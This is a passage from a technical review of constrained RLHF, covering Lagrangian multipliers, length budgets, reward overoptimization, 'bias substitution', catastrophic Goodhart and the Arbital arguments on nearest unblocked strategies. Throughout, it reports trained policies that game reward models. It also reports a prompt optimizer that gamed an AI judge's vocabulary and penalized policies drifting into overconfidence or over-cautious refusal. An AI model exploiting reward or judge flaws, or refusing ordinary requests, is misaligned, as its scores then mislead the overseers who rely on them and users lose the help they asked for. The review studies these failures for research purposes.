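The Lagrangian adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

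L(π, λ) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ(E_π[φ] − b).

If a policy breaks the limit, L falls without bound as λ increases. If the policy meets the limit, the lowest value of L is the original objective, reached at λ = 0. So the policy whose lowest value of L is highest solves the constrained problem. As long as some policy meets the limit with room to spare, one can also find the best policy for each λ first and then choose λ.

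For a given λ, the best policy is the one from the previous section on fixed penalties, π_λ ∝ π₀ · exp((r − λφ)/β). Substituting it into L leaves a function of λ alone,

g(λ) = β · E[log Z_λ(x)] + λb,

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The solution minimizes g over λ ≥ 0. The slope of g is b − E[φ] under π_λ, and it never decreases as λ grows, because a larger penalty cannot raise the average of φ. That leaves two possibilities. Either λ = 0 and the policy already meets the limit, or λ is positive, the slope is zero and E[φ] = b. One equation, known as complementary slackness, covers both:

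λ · (E_π[φ] − b) = 0.

The constrained problem is a case of posterior regularization. Its objective equals −β · KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant, where π* is the optimal policy without the limit. The constrained policy is therefore the KL projection of π* onto the set of policies that meet the limit.

During training, the multiplier follows the same update rule as a learned multiplier for a reward model, except that the violation, E_π[φ] − b, is estimated from each batch of the policy's new responses. Setting the step size to zero gives a fixed penalty. In the example with long responses, the multiplier would settle at 0.595 for β = 1 and at 0.959 for β = 0.1, so the designer would not need to calculate either value.

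### Why the policy ends exactly at its limit

When a constraint binds (its multiplier is positive), the reward pushes the policy towards more φ than the limit b allows. A policy below the limit could move slightly towards π*, improve the objective and still comply, so the best policy sits exactly at the limit. The multiplier measures how much the objective would improve per unit of slight loosening in b.

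The policy therefore reproduces any mistake in b. If the right share of long responses is 50% and the designer writes 60%, the policy produces 60%. Mistakes in measuring φ have a similar effect. Suppose the limit is an average of 300 words, but the word counter skips tables. If the limit binds, the policy will average 300 words outside tables, plus whatever it puts inside them, where extra words carry no penalty. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) proves that maximizing reward can amplify the errors of a learned safety filter even when its average error is small.

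Sampling error matters as well. If training stops when the estimated average equals the limit, a fresh sample will exceed the limit about half the time. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by adding a margin. They train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, called the cost model, and require

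average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ limit,

where K depends on the sample size and the confidence the designer wants. Afterwards they compute an upper confidence bound on held-out prompts and release the policy only if the bound is within the limit.

This method met all five of the increasingly strict limits tested, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the margin, missed the two strictest. Each method had only one trial per limit, so this is weak evidence. In 30 trials with a smaller model and the loosest limit, the new method never returned a policy that broke the limit. The guarantee applies to the cost model's average score and assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. If the cost model scores a harmful response as harmless, the test doesn't detect the error.

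### Adaptive multipliers in practice

Many developers already use an adaptive multiplier, though they don't call it that. A common version of PPO raises β when the policy's KL divergence exceeds a target and lowers it otherwise.

In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the method to response length, maximizing correctness on mathematics problems subject to an average budget of B tokens. The direct penalty, proportional to L − B for a response of length L, kept rewarding shorter answers even below the budget and drove the policy towards extremely short ones. They therefore penalize only the excess over B and adjust the penalty's multiplier according to the average length. They also cap the multiplier so that a correct answer of any permitted length scores above a wrong one.

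Training with a budget of 2,000 tokens shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer from 5,176 tokens to 2,462 across four test sets, while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. A method with a fixed length coefficient reached 47.2% accuracy with an average of 3,277 tokens. Ordinary training with no length term had already cut the average to 3,484 tokens, so the budget accounts for less than half of the total reduction. The average still exceeded 2,000 because the budget applied to the training prompts. Average length ranged from 1,556 tokens on the MATH test set to 3,976 on harder competition problems.

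The training algorithm can also interfere with the multipliers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which LACONIC uses, divides each response's score by the standard deviation of scores for the same prompt. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that raising one multiplier then changes the weight of every other term. If reward and cost are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, raising the cost's multiplier λ from 0 to 3 divides the reward's weight by about 3.2. Standardizing each term separately before combining them avoids this.

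Convergence is another difficulty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the usual guarantee covers only the average policy over training steps, and that averaging a large network's weights can't be relied on to reproduce that policy. In the example with no KL penalty, a policy could alternate between all long and all short responses during training and average 60% long, but neither version would meet the target. The paper proposes a fixed weight on any excess over the limit, so a policy that complies incurs no penalty. In the example at β = 0.1, any weight above 0.959 would give exactly 60%, so the designer only has to choose a large enough weight. This is the same device as slack with a penalty in posterior regularization, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt such penalties from their criticism. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via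 Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the adaptive multipliers and instead changes the updates so that the final policy converges.

### Holding each reward at its useful limit

In an early application to RLHF, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) put limits on the rewards themselves. They studied policies trained on several reward models at once. Each model's score stops tracking quality at a different value, which they call its proxy point, so no single stopping time can suit them all.

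The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how much the model's reply overlapped with the reply in the dataset, and the other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking or informing. An average of six other text metrics stood in for true quality. When the researchers trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They fitted a surface to the results to find the pair of reward values with the highest average. This pair differed from the two proxy points, which are the values where the average peaked for each reward separately.

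They then compared several ways to use those values:

- standard PPO with fixed weights on the two rewards
- a penalty on the squared distance from each proxy point
- maximizing both rewards, with each proxy point as an upper limit
- staying as close as possible to the original model, with each reward at or above its proxy point
- the same, with each reward exactly at its proxy point.

The last two did best over five random seeds, with the exact version slightly ahead by the end. The exact version also held up better than standard PPO when the researchers trained three times longer. Using upper limits did worse, probably because maximizing a reward while capping it made training unstable. The fourth is again a projection in the sense of posterior regularization, since it finds the policy nearest to the original model among those whose average rewards reach the stated bounds.

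The results depended on the thresholds, as complementary slackness would suggest. Setting them 10% higher made the policy over-optimize both rewards, and setting them 10% lower made quality level off too early. Finding them took ten preliminary training runs, although a search that adjusted them during one longer run also worked well. Either way, the method needs some access to true quality. The six-metric average is a weak substitute for human judgement, because the researchers chose it to show overoptimization rather than to match human ratings.

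*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a reward model built from a language model. It used clipping to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1, because under the earlier smooth function they stayed high too long after the policy met its constraints.

### Several groups of judges

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) is a more recent theoretical study of what a designer can guarantee when the limit itself comes from comparisons. The dataset is fixed, and two groups, or "oracles", judge the same pairs of responses. The policy should maximize the first group's reward r₁, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping the second group's average reward r₂ above a minimum. The two sets of judgements can also represent two criteria, such as safety and helpfulness.

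The method fits both rewards, then finds the single multiplier by minimizing a function like g above. With high probability, the policy falls short of the minimum by at most

ε₂ + L̂R/(T + 1),

where ε₂ bounds the error in the estimate of r₂, T is the number of steps, and L̂ and R are constants that can be computed from the fitted rewards. More steps remove the second term, but only more comparisons reduce ε₂, which shrinks with the square root of their number. A conservative version raises the required minimum by ε₂. If it finds a solution, the policy meets the true minimum with high probability, at some cost in r₁.

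The guarantee depends on strong assumptions:

- Both groups judge according to the Bradley–Terry formula.
- Each true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out a reward network that learns its own features.
- The reference policy gives every possible response some probability, and the comparisons vary enough to determine the weights.
- Some policy exceeds the minimum with room to spare.
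- The method can compute averages over prompts and responses exactly, which is realistic for a short list of candidate responses but not for free text.

Comparisons leave an unknown constant in each prompt's scores. This becomes a problem when a constraint sets an absolute minimum for the average reward, because the constant affects whether the average exceeds that minimum. Latham and Moharrami point out that requiring a minimum gain over the reference policy would avoid this.

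An experiment tested the method on about 74,000 safety and helpfulness comparisons, maximizing safety subject to a minimum helpfulness score of −0.6473. On the training data, the policy's average helpfulness score was −0.6479, just below the minimum, and its safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. It met the minimum on 7,000 test examples. These scores come from the fitted models, and the policy only chose between two existing responses to each prompt, so the experiment shows that the optimization works but doesn't show whether people were better off. The basic form of the error bound grows exponentially with the size of the fitted weights, which were so large here that the bound would be too loose to be useful.

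### Beliefs or behaviour

A constraint can apply either to how the reward model ranks responses or to what the policy does, and the same number can mean very different things in the two cases.

Suppose posterior regularization succeeds, and long responses win exactly 60% of comparisons because each scores 0.405 points higher than any short one. If the reference policy writes long responses half the time, the optimal policy writes them 60% of the time at β = 1, but 98% of the time at β = 0.1. The reward model satisfies its constraint in both cases. A 60% limit on the policy would hold at either setting, because the multiplier is adjusted based on how often the policy writes long responses.

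However, limiting the policy does not change the reward model, so developers who use the same reward model to train another policy, or to pick the best of several responses, have to impose the limit again. The policy will also write its long responses where the reward model overrates length most, which may not be where length helps readers. A claim about quality, such as "padding adds nothing", therefore belongs in the reward model, while a requirement on the policy's overall behavior, such as an average length or a maximum rate of harmful answers, belongs in policy training.

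A designer can both correct the reward model and limit the policy. In the example at β = 0.1, correcting the reward model's preference for length from 1 point to 0.405 would lower the multiplier needed for the 60% limit from 0.959 to 0.365. A large multiplier at the end of training is a warning that the reward still strongly favors exceeding the limit, and that the policy could gain a lot of reward by exploiting any gap in how the designer measures φ.

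## Why can a constraint that holds on the training data fail after optimization?

A constraint on an average can hold exactly for the responses a developer checks and still fail for the responses a trained policy writes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores one of them, a rare kind of long answer, very highly.

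| Kind of answer | Share under the reference policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 0 |
| Ordinary long | 45% | −0.2 |
| Rare long | 5% | 1.8 |

The long answers have an average reward of (0.45 × −0.2 + 0.05 × 1.8) / 0.5 = 0, the same as the short ones, so the constraint that length has no effect on average reward holds exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, long answers win 49% of comparisons with short ones, well within a 60% limit.

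The next table shows what happens when a policy reaches the closed-form optimum, π₀ · exp(r/β), for this reward.

| β | Rare long answers | All long answers | Average reward of long answers | Long beats short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5% | 50% | 0 | 49% |
| 1 | 25.8% | 57.3% | 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 69.5% | 81.0% | 1.52 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 1.79 | 86% |

The reward model is the same in every row, but it now gives long answers much higher rewards than short ones, and they break the 60% limit even at β = 1. Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. It selects the rare kind of answer whenever one appears among the candidates, which happens 56% of the time with 16 samples and 96% with 64.

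The cause is that the constraint and the optimizer depend on different averages. The constraint fixes the average of r over long answers. The optimal policy's odds of writing a long answer depend on the average of exp(r/β), in which high scores count for far more. When optimization is weak, the logarithm of that second average is roughly

mean of r / β + variance of r / (2β²).

The constraint made the mean scores equal, but scores for long answers have a variance of 0.36 and scores for short ones have none, so the policy still gains by writing long answers. A penalty that matches the whole distribution of scores, like the one Wang and colleagues used, would have penalized this difference.

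These numbers don't show whether the result is bad. The policy has improved if the rare long answers are careful worked solutions, but it has become much worse if they are padded with invented references that the reward model scores as real scholarship.

### Routes to failure

In the example, the average held only for the mix of answers that the reference policy writes. An average can also depend on which responses the developer picked for the audit. Lamparth and colleagues construct a reward in which a feature x contributes x + x². Fitting a straight line to responses centred on x = 0 gives a slope of 1, but fitting it to responses centred on x = −1.5 gives about −1.4. To remove the measured slope, a designer would subtract x from the reward in the first case and add 1.4x in the second. With the same reward model and reference policy, subtracting x lowers the optimized policy's true reward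 by 0.10, while adding 1.4x raises it by 0.14.

Optimization pressure can also move to a correlated feature. Suppose a reward model gives one point per standard deviation for length and one for confidence. Hedging takes words, so suppose also that the two features have a correlation of −0.5 in the reference policy's answers. The reward for length favors long answers, which tend to hedge, so it partly cancels the reward for confidence. If the features are normally distributed, the optimal policy's average confidence is 0.5/β. Removing the reward for length doubles it to 1/β, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. Lamparth and colleagues saw a similar shift when they penalized length in training.

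Sometimes the constraint is false because length partly reflects quality. Suppose an extra hundred words are worth 0.3 points to readers on average, and the reward model adds 0.4 points for them. A constraint that length must not affect reward subtracts the full 0.4 when only 0.1 should be subtracted, which changes the error from +0.1 to −0.3. If the reference policy writes the longer and shorter versions equally often, the ideal odds of the longer one at β = 0.1 are about 20 to 1. The uncorrected reward gives odds of about 55 to 1, and the constrained reward gives 1 to 1.

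The feature the designer measures may not be the one that matters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an optimizer revised a model's instructions to improve its score from an AI judge. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, which raised the share of explanations that passed the judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model's precision in identifying defects did not change. A constraint such as "explanations must match the reference reasoning" would have looked much better satisfied, because the judge was measuring word choice.

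### What happens when a designer removes one feature

Lamparth and colleagues analyse corrections that target one feature at a time. They start with a list of measurable features φ₁, …, φ_K, such as length, confidence and flattery. A feature is spurious if it does not help predict the true reward once the prompt and the other features are known.

They then measure how much a reward model depends on each feature by linear regression over the audit distribution. Writing Φ for the column of features, the vector of linear reliances is

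g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ · E[Φ · r].

The number gᵢ is the change in score that goes with one more unit of feature i when the other features stay the same. The basic correction subtracts that feature's contribution:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − gᵢ · φᵢ(x, y).

After the correction, the reliance on feature i is exactly zero on the audit distribution, and the other reliances are unchanged. A developer who checks only the audit distribution will always find that the correction worked, but the same regression on the optimized policy's responses can give different reliances.

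The correction can also change the overall size of the scores. In one of the paper's examples, removing a feature increases the root-mean-square score by 26%, because that feature had been partly cancelling the others. This has the same effect as lowering β by about a fifth.

Like ODIN's correlation, the regression pools responses to different prompts. If hard questions receive both longer answers and higher scores, the regression counts part of the score difference as a reward for length. Lamparth and colleagues therefore define a second version of the correction that first subtracts each prompt's average.

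They classify a correction's effect by comparing the optimal policies before and after it. They check for changes in the average true reward and in the average of any other spurious feature.

| Change in true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
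| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

The classification has two odd consequences. A change in either direction counts, so a correction that removes the reward for length and also reduces flattery is a "contaminated" success, although most people would be pleased with it. A partly informative feature such as length generally doesn't count as spurious, so the classification doesn't record pressure that moves onto it. The researchers acknowledge the second point and describe their count of substitutions as conservative.

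### Why an audit can't tell the outcomes apart

The paper's main theorem covers every score computable on the audit distribution from the original reward, the corrected reward, the true reward and the features. These scores include ranking accuracy and the headline results of benchmarks such as RewardBench. The theorem states that there are four situations in which each score has the same value, but the correction leads to success in one, contaminated success in another, substitution in a third and overcorrection in the last. Knowing the true reward of every audited response would therefore not help someone tell the four situations apart.

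In the proof, each response has three features, called length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, while the reward model adds up all three. In the audit set, the features are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The measured reliance on each is therefore 1, and removing length leaves confidence plus quality.

Only the reference policy varies between the four situations. Its responses also have normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1, but length can be correlated with the other two. Let Σ be the matrix of correlations and c the weights in the reward. Multiplying the reference density by exp(cᵀy/β) gives

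exp(−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y + cᵀy/β),

which, after completing the square, is a normal density with mean Σc/β and the same Σ. The correction changes c from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1). Average confidence therefore changes by −1/β times its correlation with length, and average quality by −1/β times its own correlation with length. The table gives the results at β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
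|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

When both correlations are zero, the correction changes neither average. The audit set and both rewards are the same in every case, so any score computed from them is also the same.

Confidence falls in the row labelled bias substitution, so the policy there is not exploiting confidence in place of length. The theorem holds either way, because with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the rest of the proof would be unchanged.

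The result is also less surprising than it first sounds. The outcome depends on the reference policy, and the audit set in the proof contains no information about that policy, so no analysis of the audit set could predict the outcome. The result matters in practice because developers score a reward model once on a fixed set of responses, then use it to train many different policies. Even with perfect labels on that set, developers couldn't tell which of those policies a correction will help.

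The companion theorem shows that a developer can classify the outcome correctly every time if they also have the responses of two optimized policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, the true rewards of those responses, and a list of the spurious features. The proof is almost immediate because the outcomes are defined by changes in averages over those responses. The theorem also applies to policies trained with DPO, since the classification doesn't depend on how the policies were trained.

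These conditions are hard to meet, however, because developers have to estimate true reward with human judges or independent tests. The test also covers only the listed features. If these are length, confidence and flattery, it can show that pressure did not move to confidence or flattery, but the policy may have started to exploit something that nobody listed. Averages can hide changes that cancel out between prompts.

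### Rare errors and extreme errors

The impossibility theorem applies only when the audit distribution differs from the distribution of the reference policy's responses. A developer who knows β can audit a sample of the reference policy's responses and weight each one by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimized policy will do. In the example with three kinds of answer, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 of the rare kind, enough for a good estimate.

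A check on sampled responses would fail if the errors were much rarer. Suppose the reward model scores all responses correctly except one in 100,000, which is worthless but scores 4 points higher than the rest. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.25, the optimal policy produces the worthless response 98.9% of the time, yet a sample of 1,000 responses drawn before optimization has only a 1% chance of containing one.

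The reward model's average error in this case is just 0.00004 points. An earlier paper that Lamparth and colleagues relate to their theorem, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), shows that limiting a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret, so the resulting policy may still fall far short of the best achievable true reward. This can happen even with a KL penalty, when the optimized policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. An expectation constraint also limits only an average, so it can fail in the same way.

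A stronger KL penalty of β = 1 would contain the error in the example by limiting the worthless response to about 0.05% of the policy's output. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. For heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

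The construction uses a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, since each of those rewards is larger than t. Suppose c = 10 and the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy. With t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.15. With t = 100,000, the probability rises to only 0.01% and the KL divergence is about 0.0024, but the average reward still increases by at least about 10. If the probability of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead, the KL divergence would stay close to 10 however high the threshold.

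A policy that moves so little from the reference policy can't have gained much true reward, provided true reward is not also heavy-tailed. Its proxy reward has increased without limit, but its answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An expectation constraint doesn't rule out a heavy-tailed error, because the error can still average exactly zero on the reference policy's responses.

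Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find one. They think ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely let both the reward and the KL divergence grow, which leaves room for true reward to grow as well. They are more worried about training that adjusts β to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy that already has a very large reward can then gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers. Bounding the reward prevents this problem but may misrepresent goals whose real value is unbounded, such as trading profits.

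The paper also proves that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The assumption of independence is the weak point, and one of the paper's counterexamples bears on constraints. Let the true reward V follow a standard normal distribution. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise it is zero. The error therefore averages zero at every level of true quality, a much stronger condition than most designers could impose. But if we keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a very high threshold, nearly all of them are mediocre ones with large positive errors. The paper gives their average true reward in the limit as 0. With normal errors it is 1, because better responses within the mediocre range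 need a slightly smaller error to qualify. In either case, the average true reward levels off as the threshold rises.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores on the Llama texts, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found nothing dangerous. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and require more than 13 units of KL divergence. The tests examined the models' scores rather than the errors in those scores, and could not cover every possible sequence. They are therefore moderate evidence that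 these two models, now a few generations old, were safe from the failure that heavy tails can cause.

Light tails did not prevent ordinary overoptimization, though. Gao and colleagues had found that true reward eventually falls, which wouldn't happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true reward, and responses with large errors tend to be bad. How errors relate to quality among high-scoring responses therefore matters as much as how extreme the errors are.

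### Distance from the reference policy

KL divergence can be a misleading measure of how much exploitation has occurred, as Wahi shows with a small example. Three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and equally worthless, but the proxy gives the second one a reward of 1.

| Policy | Probabilities of the three responses | KL divergence | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
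| Reference | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Far | 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Near | 0.333, 0.4, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The policy that moved about twenty times as far exploits the reward less than the reference policy does, because it moved away from the overrated response.

Distance does limit how much the proxy's average error can change, again by Pinsker's inequality. If the errors all lie within a range of width M, the change is at most M · √(KL/2). For the near policy the limit is 0.08, and the average error rose by 0.07. For the far policy the limit is 0.37, and the overestimate fell by 0.18. The limit assumes bounded errors, so it doesn't conflict with the result on heavy tails.

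A second example, with five responses, shows that the location of an error matters as well as its size. When the proxy overrated two rare, poor responses, the optimized policy's true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 as optimization grew stronger. True reward fell from the start when the proxy instead overrated the most common response, which was also the worst. When optimization begins, true reward changes in proportion to its covariance with the proxy reward under the reference policy, and in this second case the covariance was negative. Stopping early or keeping β high would only have limited the loss of true reward.

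So a small KL divergence from the reference policy is not evidence that the constraint still holds. In the example with three kinds of answer, long answers exceed a 60% win rate at β = 1, where the divergence is only about 0.2.

### Older arguments about blocked strategies

Writers on AI safety predicted something like bias substitution years before anyone measured it in language models. Two mid-2010s articles on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, give the general argument.

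Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose best strategy for its goal is some X. If the programmers add a penalty that excludes X, the new best strategy may be the one most similar to X that avoids the penalty. In the article's example, programmers build an AI to make people happy and find it planning to give them heroin. They penalize heroin, and it plans to use cocaine. They penalize every known drug, and it starts to design a new one. Each fix works until the AI becomes more capable and has more options.

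Arbital's *Edge instantiation* explains why the best-scoring strategy is often strange. Maximizing a score that covers only some of the things people care about tends to push the others to extreme values, a point the article credits to Stuart Russell. An AI that maximizes the number of smiling faces would make each face as small as possible. An AI told to fill a cauldron without moving more than 50 kilograms could build other machines that move the rest of the water.

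The formula for the optimal policy is consistent with much of this. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring response that the reference policy can produce at all, as in the example where one kind of answer rose from 5% to 99%. Penalizing that response would only shift its probability to other responses.

After a penalty blocks one exploit, the policy may adopt an unrelated one rather than a close variant, because the KL penalty makes common responses easier to reach than rare ones. Suppose a close variant has a reward of 3 and the reference policy produces it once in a million responses, while an unrelated exploit has a reward of 2 and appears once in a hundred. At a KL weight of β = 1, the optimal policy produces the unrelated exploit about 3,700 times as often as the variant. The variant becomes the more common of the two only when β falls below about 0.11.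 A developer who watches only for close variants of the old exploit could miss the new one.

Both arguments also apply only if the optimizer can reach far beyond familiar behaviour. If the rewards of all responses lie within 5 points of each other, the optimal policy at β = 1 can raise the probability of any response by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148. A response that the reference policy produces once in a billion samples therefore stays very rare. At β = 0.1 the maximum factor is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to guarantee that such a response stays rare.

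The articles state that the nearest-unblocked argument applies only when an AI searches for whatever satisfies the goal, the domain is too complicated to list every variant, and the AI lacks a complete specification of what people value. It doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, where a programmer can check every square. Lamparth and colleagues' analysis adds the condition that removing a reward for one feature shifts another only if something links the two, such as a correlation in the reference policy's responses. In their model, if length is uncorrelated with confidence, removing the reward for length leaves confidence unchanged.

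*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result related to edge instantiation. Its proxy includes only some of the attributes that people value, and an overall limit means that more of one attribute can require less of another. Under conditions such as diminishing returns on each attribute, optimizing the proxy eventually makes people worse off, whichever attributes it includes. Kwa and colleagues' more reassuring theorem assumes that the proxy's error is independent of true reward. That assumption fails when attributes compete for a shared resource, because raising the proxy reward then takes resources from the attributes it omits. A length limit creates this competition, since words used for a confident summary are not available for caveats.

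One reader objected in a comment on the nearest-unblocked article that nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes a goal minus a list of penalties, because the design would so obviously fail. The reply was that the problem appears in any system that takes a maximum over a rich set of options. Developers do train policies on reward models with a length correction, which are fairly close to the design the reader dismissed. The KL penalty makes the optimization much weaker than the kind the articles discuss, so these systems are only a mild test of the argument.

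The articles' main worry was about systems that become more capable after someone has corrected them. In the formula, a more capable model is a new reference policy that often produces responses its predecessor almost never produced. Lamparth and colleagues' proof changes only the reference policy. A correction that worked with the earlier model can therefore overcorrect or cause substitution with the new one, even though the reward model and its audit results are the same.

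## What has happened when policies were optimized against corrected rewards?

Few experiments have corrected a reward for one feature, trained a policy on the result and measured several other features of the policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues ran the most direct of these experiments, testing whether the bias substitution in their theory occurs in ordinary RLHF. They also re-tested two published corrections and surveyed 30 works to see what the original researchers had measured.

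### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on chat requests from the public dataset UltraFeedback. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the responses, and the researchers subtracted λ points from each score for every 100 tokens in the response. They trained for 600 steps with λ = 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value.

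They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right. They measured sycophancy by counting how often the policy gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back. The table gives averages over the four seeds.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
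|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the heavier penalty, the policy gave shorter answers and maintained its multiple-choice accuracy, but it got many more trivia questions wrong while expressing slightly more confidence. Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution, in which optimization pressure shifts from length to confidence.

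The control runs used λ = 0 with the same reward model, prompts and number of steps, so they show what reinforcement learning does without the penalty. RLHF might have caused the overconfidence by itself, since Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had found preliminary signs in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that it makes answers more assertive. But accuracy and confidence in the control runs stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty must have caused the change.

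The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but it is less clear that the penalty caused this by moving optimization pressure onto confidence. About four fifths of the growth came from the fall in accuracy, and a policy that got worse at trivia while stating roughly the same confidence would show a similar gap.

Penalizing length could plausibly favor confident answers, since caveats take up words and reward models can score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. However, the researchers did not check whether the reward model favored confidence in the policy's own answers. Accuracy can also fall for a simpler reason. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that naively adding a length penalty often worsens performance even when training on problems with checkable answers, where the main reward is for correctness and confidence earns nothing.

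The penalized policy may also have lost accuracy because it refused to answer more often, which Lamparth and colleagues did not measure. They think this unlikely, partly because no rescaling of the confidence scores could explain the lower accuracy. But a refusal counts as a wrong answer however confidence is scaled, so this argument doesn't rule out refusals.

An earlier experiment by Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), described in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, gives some reason to check. They trained three policies of seven or eight billion parameters using PPO and the same kind of penalty. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the policies' win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining exploit was over-cautious refusal. This evidence is qualitative and includes no measured comparison with an unpenalized policy.

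Without a penalty, training lengthened the average answer by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped responses at 256 tokens during training. The lighter penalty was enough to undo that growth. At that strength, TriviaQA accuracy was 0.52 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.57), so the experiment can't distinguish a small loss from none. The loss is clear only at λ = 8, where answers became shorter than the original model's. Even there, the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.52, which suggests that the four seeds gave quite different results.

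The lighter penalty is therefore more relevant to a designer who only wants to cancel a reward for length, and the evidence that it does harm is weak. But designers rarely know the right strength in advance, and one who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have seen no problem with λ = 8.

The experiment was also limited to one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The researchers added the penalty to the score and left the reward model unchanged. A reward model trained to respect a constraint could learn to discount padding and still reward useful detail, whereas a fixed penalty per token treats the two alike. The researchers also used TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality, although they trained the policy on general chat requests, and they did not rate its chat answers.

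The experiment also shows only an early stage of optimization, far from the end point that the theory describes. In the closed-form optimum at the experiment's β of 0.02, the heavier penalty would multiply a response's probability by about 55 for each token removed. GRPO's rescaling of scores weakens that pressure, but a fully optimized policy would still write answers much shorter than 170 tokens.

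### Two published corrections under best-of-n

In the second experiment, Lamparth and colleagues tested two length corrections to the scores of five reward models, using best-of-n sampling instead of training. For each prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 responses and a reward model selected one. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general chat requests, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

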